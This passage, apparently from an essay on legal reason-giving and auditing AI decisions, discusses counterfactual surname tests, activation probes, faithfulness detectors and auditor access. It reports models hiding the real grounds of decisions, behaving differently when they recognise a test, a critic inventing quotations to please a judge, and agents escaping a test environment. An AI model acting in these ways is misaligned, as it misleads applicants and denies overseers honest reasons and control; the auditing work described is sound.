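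Judges and officials also have reputations to protect, and many judges write partly to avoid reversal. A model loses nothing if the auditor shows that its letter was false. Developers can build a penalty into training, but a model trained this way learns to satisfy whoever assigns the penalty. The critic that invented quotations, for example, had learned from a judge that accepted them as real. It makes more sense to put pressure on the fund and the developer, which do have reputations and legal duties, such as by having the auditor publish how often she overturns the fund's scores. In the humanities case, Judge McMahon likewise held the officials responsible for what ChatGPT had written.

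Finally, the law expects people to stand by the reasons they give. If a panel tells the library that two volunteers are too few, the next applicant can hold the panel to it. A model normally marks each application without any memory of the last one, so it may later praise another project for its small, committed team. A new version may also apply a different standard. The fund can make this commitment itself by keeping a searchable list of its past reasons and explaining any departure from them, just as courts require agencies to explain changes in policy. It could also give the model earlier decisions to follow, but the model would then repeat the mistakes in them.

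### Do reasons need a reasoner?

Even if the library's letter passed all these tests, some lawyers would object that nobody had really given the library a reason. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that explaining a decision to someone treats that person as a rational agent. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that to live under unreasoned authority is to be "a mere object of the law".

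This is why they reject the view that an agency need only explain how its system works in general. They imagine an official who refuses a benefit. When the applicant asks why, she describes how she got her job and what she does to avoid bias. Her answer may be true and informative, but it does not tell the applicant why she refused this request. They also consider the reply that human minds are as opaque as algorithms. They concede that nobody can trace what happens in an official's brain, but the law requires only the considerations she acted on.

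Sarid and Ben-Zvi wrote about systems that make predictions without giving reasons. A language model does produce reasons, but Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that this is not enough. He regards the text as a simulation of reasoning, because the model predicts words and has no experience of the hardship a refusal can cause. He argues that in many cases a person should have to work through the applicant's arguments and state the reasons. In support, he cites the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had relied on a summary of people's submissions about a sacred site. One judge held that the minister had "to apply his own mind" to the submissions themselves. Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as fishing licences.

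Pasquale's main example is Nevada's unemployment agency, which planned to have a Google model draft rulings on disputed claims. A human referee would review and sign each one, and the agency expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale fears that referees will approve whatever the model writes.

One reply is that respect also depends on what a letter contains. If the fund sent the library a full and accurate account of its four marks, with page references, the library could correct mistakes and prepare a better application. A standard paragraph signed by an official who had barely read the file would help it much less, and public bodies were sending such letters long before language models existed. This view fits Slosser's position that machines should meet the same standard as officials. Pasquale could answer that officials' carelessness does not justify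 accepting even less thought, and that an official who did read the file can at least be sorry about the result.

Another reply is that the fund could adopt the reasons as its own. If an official reads the application, agrees with the assessment, signs it and answers the library's questions, then someone has considered the library's case and will defend the decision. But it is hard to tell this official from one who only signs. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which would be expensive and would require a workable definition of rubber-stamping. The fund could run a rougher test by occasionally giving its officials a draft with a deliberate error, such as a claim that the application has no timetable when there is one on page nine, and counting how many notice.

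The objection from respect therefore applies mostly to letting a model decide, or write the final reasons, without a person who takes responsibility for them. It is not an objection to auditing the model's judgments. The case for auditing is stronger if officials are tempted to sign whatever the model produces.

### How the features compare

| Legal feature | Defects it can catch | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
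| A record fixed at the time of decision | Inaccurate reasons, misapplied rules, and some unfaithful letters if the record includes the chain of thought | A false record can look the same as a true one, and the fund can save only the run it prefers |
| No new reasons later | Inadequate or inaccurate reasons that the fund would like to replace | A model can write an after-the-fact explanation within seconds |
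| A finding on every criterion | Inadequate reasons, including letters that leave out part of the problem | A model can fill in every heading whether or not the finding affected the mark |
| A method that fits the question | Inadequate reasons | Software can check fixed limits, but vague criteria need a reader |
| An answer to the strongest objection | Inadequate and inaccurate reasons | The critic must be better than the judge, and the judge must check the critic's claims |
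| Like treatment of like cases | Some unfaithful reasons, and unequal explanations | It needs many decisions, and no two applications match exactly |
| Remand | None by itself, but it lets the fund correct inadequate or inaccurate reasons | The system may improve the letter without reconsidering the score |

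## Can an auditor check an AI in ways a court cannot check a person?

To decide whether Carolyn Wright was kept off the jury because of her race, the Supreme Court had to compare her with white candidates who also differed from her in other ways. An auditor who suspects that a model denied someone a care allowance because of their surname can change only the surname and run the same file again. She can repeat this as often as she likes, and earlier runs will not affect later ones.

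### How to change one fact

As an audit procedure, the counterfactual test has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a fact that should make no difference, such as the surname.
2. She makes two versions of each file that differ only in that fact.
3. She runs both versions several times under the council's real instructions, because a model can give different answers to the same file.
4. She compares how often the model refuses each version.
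5. Where the decision changed, she checks whether the reasons mention the fact.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this and tested seven models that screened applications for jobs, loans and university places. For each task, a language model read 30 sample files and suggested facts that might sway a decision. The researchers then produced the paired files and compared how often decisions changed in each direction. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, 60 applicants get an interview only under a woman's name and 20 only under a man's. Chance alone would split those 80 changes about evenly, so the imbalance is strong evidence of a bias of 40 interviews in 1,000, or four percentage points.

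In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people, mostly by three to five points. The researchers counted only influences that the models cited in 30% or fewer of the cases where the decision changed. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the applicant's debts as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and it mentioned religion in neither. METR had expected biases this simple to leave no trace in the text. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background, more so than the other models, and sometimes dismissed it as irrelevant.

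Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to hide that it was doing so. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases planted this way.

### What would an audit of 1,000 decisions find?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a council's model decides 1,000 applications and the applicant's surname changes the outcome in 100 of them. The stated reasons include the surname in 20 of those 100 cases.

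A reader who goes through all 1,000 letters and misses nothing will find the 20 that admit the surname mattered. She will conclude that surnames affect 2% of decisions, when the true figure is 10%, because the letters for the other 80 affected applicants give her no cause for suspicion.

The auditor instead runs every file again under a different surname, and all 100 altered decisions change. But suppose the model also reverses itself on 5% of files for no reason at all. That adds 45 of the other 900, so she sees 145 changes. To measure this background rate, she runs the original files a second time without altering anything, and 50 decisions change. The share of decisions that the surname altered is then:

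(14.5% − 5%) ÷ (100% − 5%) = 10%

She divides by 95% because a few of the decisions that changed with the surname would have changed by chance anyway. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula to estimate how often a model's own preferences bias its answers.

The auditor now knows that the surname altered about 100 decisions, but not which of the 145 they are. If a caseworker spends an hour reviewing each one, about 45 hours will be spent on files where the surname made no difference. These false alarms also lower the auditor's estimate of the model's admission rate. Twenty admissions out of 145 changes is 14%, but out of the roughly 100 real cases it is about 20%. She could identify most of the real cases by running each of the 145 files ten more times under each surname, which would take 2,900 runs.

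Even then, the auditor knows only how often the model refuses, not what caused a particular refusal letter. If the model refuses an applicant seven times in ten under her own surname and four times in ten under another, her surname has made refusal more likely, but nobody can say whether it caused the refusal she actually received.

Researchers can report a bias that isn't there if they don't check how often a model changes its answers when questions are merely reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed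 a larger effect than rewording did. The method can still detect real bias, as it clearly did for gender when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Rewording the file is a stricter comparison than running it again unchanged, because swapping a surname also changes the text. The council's auditor could change an equally trivial detail, such as the applicant's street name, and compare how often the decision changes with how often it changes after a surname swap.

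### What the repeated runs can miss

The test covers only the facts that somebody thinks of changing. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) measured a bias of 5.8% from cues about authority and 2.2% from demographic details, so an audit of names alone would have missed the larger influence. A language model can widen the search by suggesting more facts to change. Arcuschin and colleagues used this method to find preferences for Spanish speakers and for formal writing that nobody had asked about. The search is still limited to what the model suggests.

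Changing one fact can also make a file odd, or change more than the auditor intended. One of the altered loan applications was from an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unusual. A surname can suggest social class as well as ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to screen out edits that also changed something else, and it rejected 42% of the proposed facts.

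A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, sets of four identical applications under names suggesting different races. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they ranked the four applicants equal every time. An auditor can't learn anything from that result, because equal ranks are also the right answer for identical applications. When the applications differed in quality and the names varied less conspicuously, the models said unprompted that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. Betley and colleagues found that telling models they were being evaluated made them less biased on average. The council's auditor should therefore mix her altered files with ordinary ones.

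With the disguised files, Vohra and Ravikiran found little sign of racial bias. None of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage showed a reliable difference, and an applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic effect they measured. This is hard to reconcile with the hiring biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, and most of Vohra and Ravikiran's runs had reasoning switched off. Finding no bias in one set-up is weak evidence that there is none in another. To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases, and it recovered the larger ones reliably but not the smallest.

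Finally, the model may change after the audit. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers can alter a model, or the software around it, without changing the version name. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. An auditor can watch for such changes to the model if the provider reveals the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, because even one extra step of training changes them enough to detect.

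When the test does find an influence, the council can take the fact out of the file, a remedy that courts mostly lack. Betley and colleagues had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, pick the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but the file labelled them at random with the names of different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models, and in 500 runs each, neither told the user that the labels had influenced its choice. Asking the agents to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An auditor who uses an AI judge should hide such labels from it too.

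### Looking for an answer before the reasoning ends

An auditor can do some checks without running the model a second time. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as the answer the AI will eventually give.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on their answers to multiple-choice questions. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

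- A probe read the activations.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- Another model read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, it had settled on.

On a general-knowledge exam, the probe and the forced answer were usually correct from the start, long before the text indicated the answer. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to "recall" a term from history and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On much harder science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and activations converged on the answer together. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between text and activations was also smaller on these questions, but it did not disappear.

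The probes were accurate enough that if DeepSeek-R1 had stopped as soon as its probe reached 95% confidence, it would have kept 97% of its score on the general exam with 68% less text. A probe trained on that exam also worked on the science questions without further training. But each model needed its own probe, and every question had four fixed options. Nobody has shown that a probe could track a judgment about "substantial help" this way.

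Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, question what such a probe detects. A model weighing several candidates writes their names, so its activations must carry the name it is about to write. In a set of logic puzzles, they applied probes just before a small model mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer, was correct 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. On general-knowledge questions, a different model's final answer was much easier to detect than the next candidate, which fits Boppana and colleagues' result. Han and colleagues object that detecting an answer still does not show when the model committed to it.

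There is better evidence that early signals can affect a model's answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a pattern in a model's activations that predicted its answer before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers strengthened or weakened that pattern, the model changed its answer and sometimes wrote false premises to support the new one.

If a model reaches its answer early, the paragraphs after it probably did not produce the decision. An early answer is not a sign of bias, since a model may decide immediately to refuse somewho plainly does not qualify, as an experienced caseworker would.

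### Can a detector put the hidden computation into words?

VERITAS, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced in October, aims at faithfulness directly. It relies on a technique that translates a model's activations at each internal stage into the words they make the model more likely to write. It works as follows:

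1. The researchers collect pairs of chains of thought on the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful.
2. They translate the activations for both into words, and keep the words that distinguish the faithful ones.
3. For a new chain of thought, they measure how strongly the activations match those words, at which internal stages, and how the match changes as the text goes on.
4. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the new text faithful or unfaithful.

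On one set of questions, activations matched words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" more strongly when the reasoning was faithful. When it was unfaithful, the match with "assess" fell almost to zero. This gives the auditor slightly more information than a score alone, but far less than a finding that the surname decided the outcome.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful texts and the share of unfaithful texts that a detector labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%. Over five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of about 75% using the activations of one small model, Qwen3-4B, and 74% using those of another, Llama-3.1-8B. The best rival methods reached about 65%. VERITAS did best at spotting reasoning that hid its reliance on a planted hint, scoring 85% and 88% with the two models. It did worst on difficult biomedical questions, scoring 64% and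 62%.

A detector trained on one set of questions kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy when the researchers applied it to another set. A detector trained on Llama's activations kept 81% to 89% when they applied it to Qwen's. These percentages overstate how well the detectors worked, because guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector moved from Llama to Qwen was right only about 56% to 60% of the time.

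A more basic problem is that other models wrote most of the reasoning VERITAS examined, and the two small models, Qwen and Llama, only read it. VERITAS therefore found signs of unfaithfulness in how a second model processed the text. These signs may be useful, but VERITAS did not observe the computation that produced the answer.

In the hypothetical example of the council's 1,000 decisions, 80 letters hide the surname's influence. A detector that was right about 75% of those letters and 75% of the other 920 would catch 60 of the 80 and wrongly flag 230 others, so about four in five of its warnings would be false. The repeated runs produced 145 warnings, of which 100 were right.

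Lie detectors show the same weakness when conditions change. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four language models instructed to lie. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

### Could these checks replace stated reasons?

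An applicant cannot learn from a probe what to dispute. If the council wrote only that its model had passed a surname test, she would not know that it had misread her doctor's letter. A model can also pass the counterfactual test by treating every surname alike, yet refuse everyone on a ground that the rules do not recognise. Decisions must still come with reasons, and someone must check whether those reasons are adequate and accurate.

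Stated reasons also leave the auditor with less to guess, because they name facts to test. If the letter relies on the applicant's cooking, the auditor can change the file to say that the applicant's daughter cooks, and see whether the model still refuses. If it keeps refusing, that suggests the cooking was irrelevant but doesn't prove it. There may be a second ground that is enough on its own, as in Arunkumar's public-housing case, and the auditor then has to change both facts to find out whether the cooking mattered.

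The letter and the repeated runs work better together. The letter sets out the reasons the council must defend, and the runs test whether the letter left any out. If the runs show that surnames alter decisions, the council should not be able to answer by pointing to a well-written letter.

### What would an outside auditor need?

The council's auditor can run the model repeatedly without seeing its internals. This requires anonymised files, the exact instructions, the model's version and permission to submit thousands of queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats generous query access as the minimum for auditing AI companies, and adds records such as incident reports and decision logs.

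Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. Extra queries helped much more than internal access in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Internal access mattered most when a dishonest company might answer the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. Their detector could do no better than guess when it saw only the final yes or no. Both experiments used tiny models with five inputs, so the results are only a rough guide to language models. Nearly all the benefit of internal access for detecting lies in the four language models came from seeing the last internal layer, the one closest to the output.

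Companies resist giving such access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests secure environments where auditors can run tests without taking anything away. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access and time. Companies and auditors may well disagree about what is appropriate.

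Outside investigators may get little access to an AI company's models and records. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. In the humanities case, by contrast, the government had to hand over the documents it had first left out of the record.
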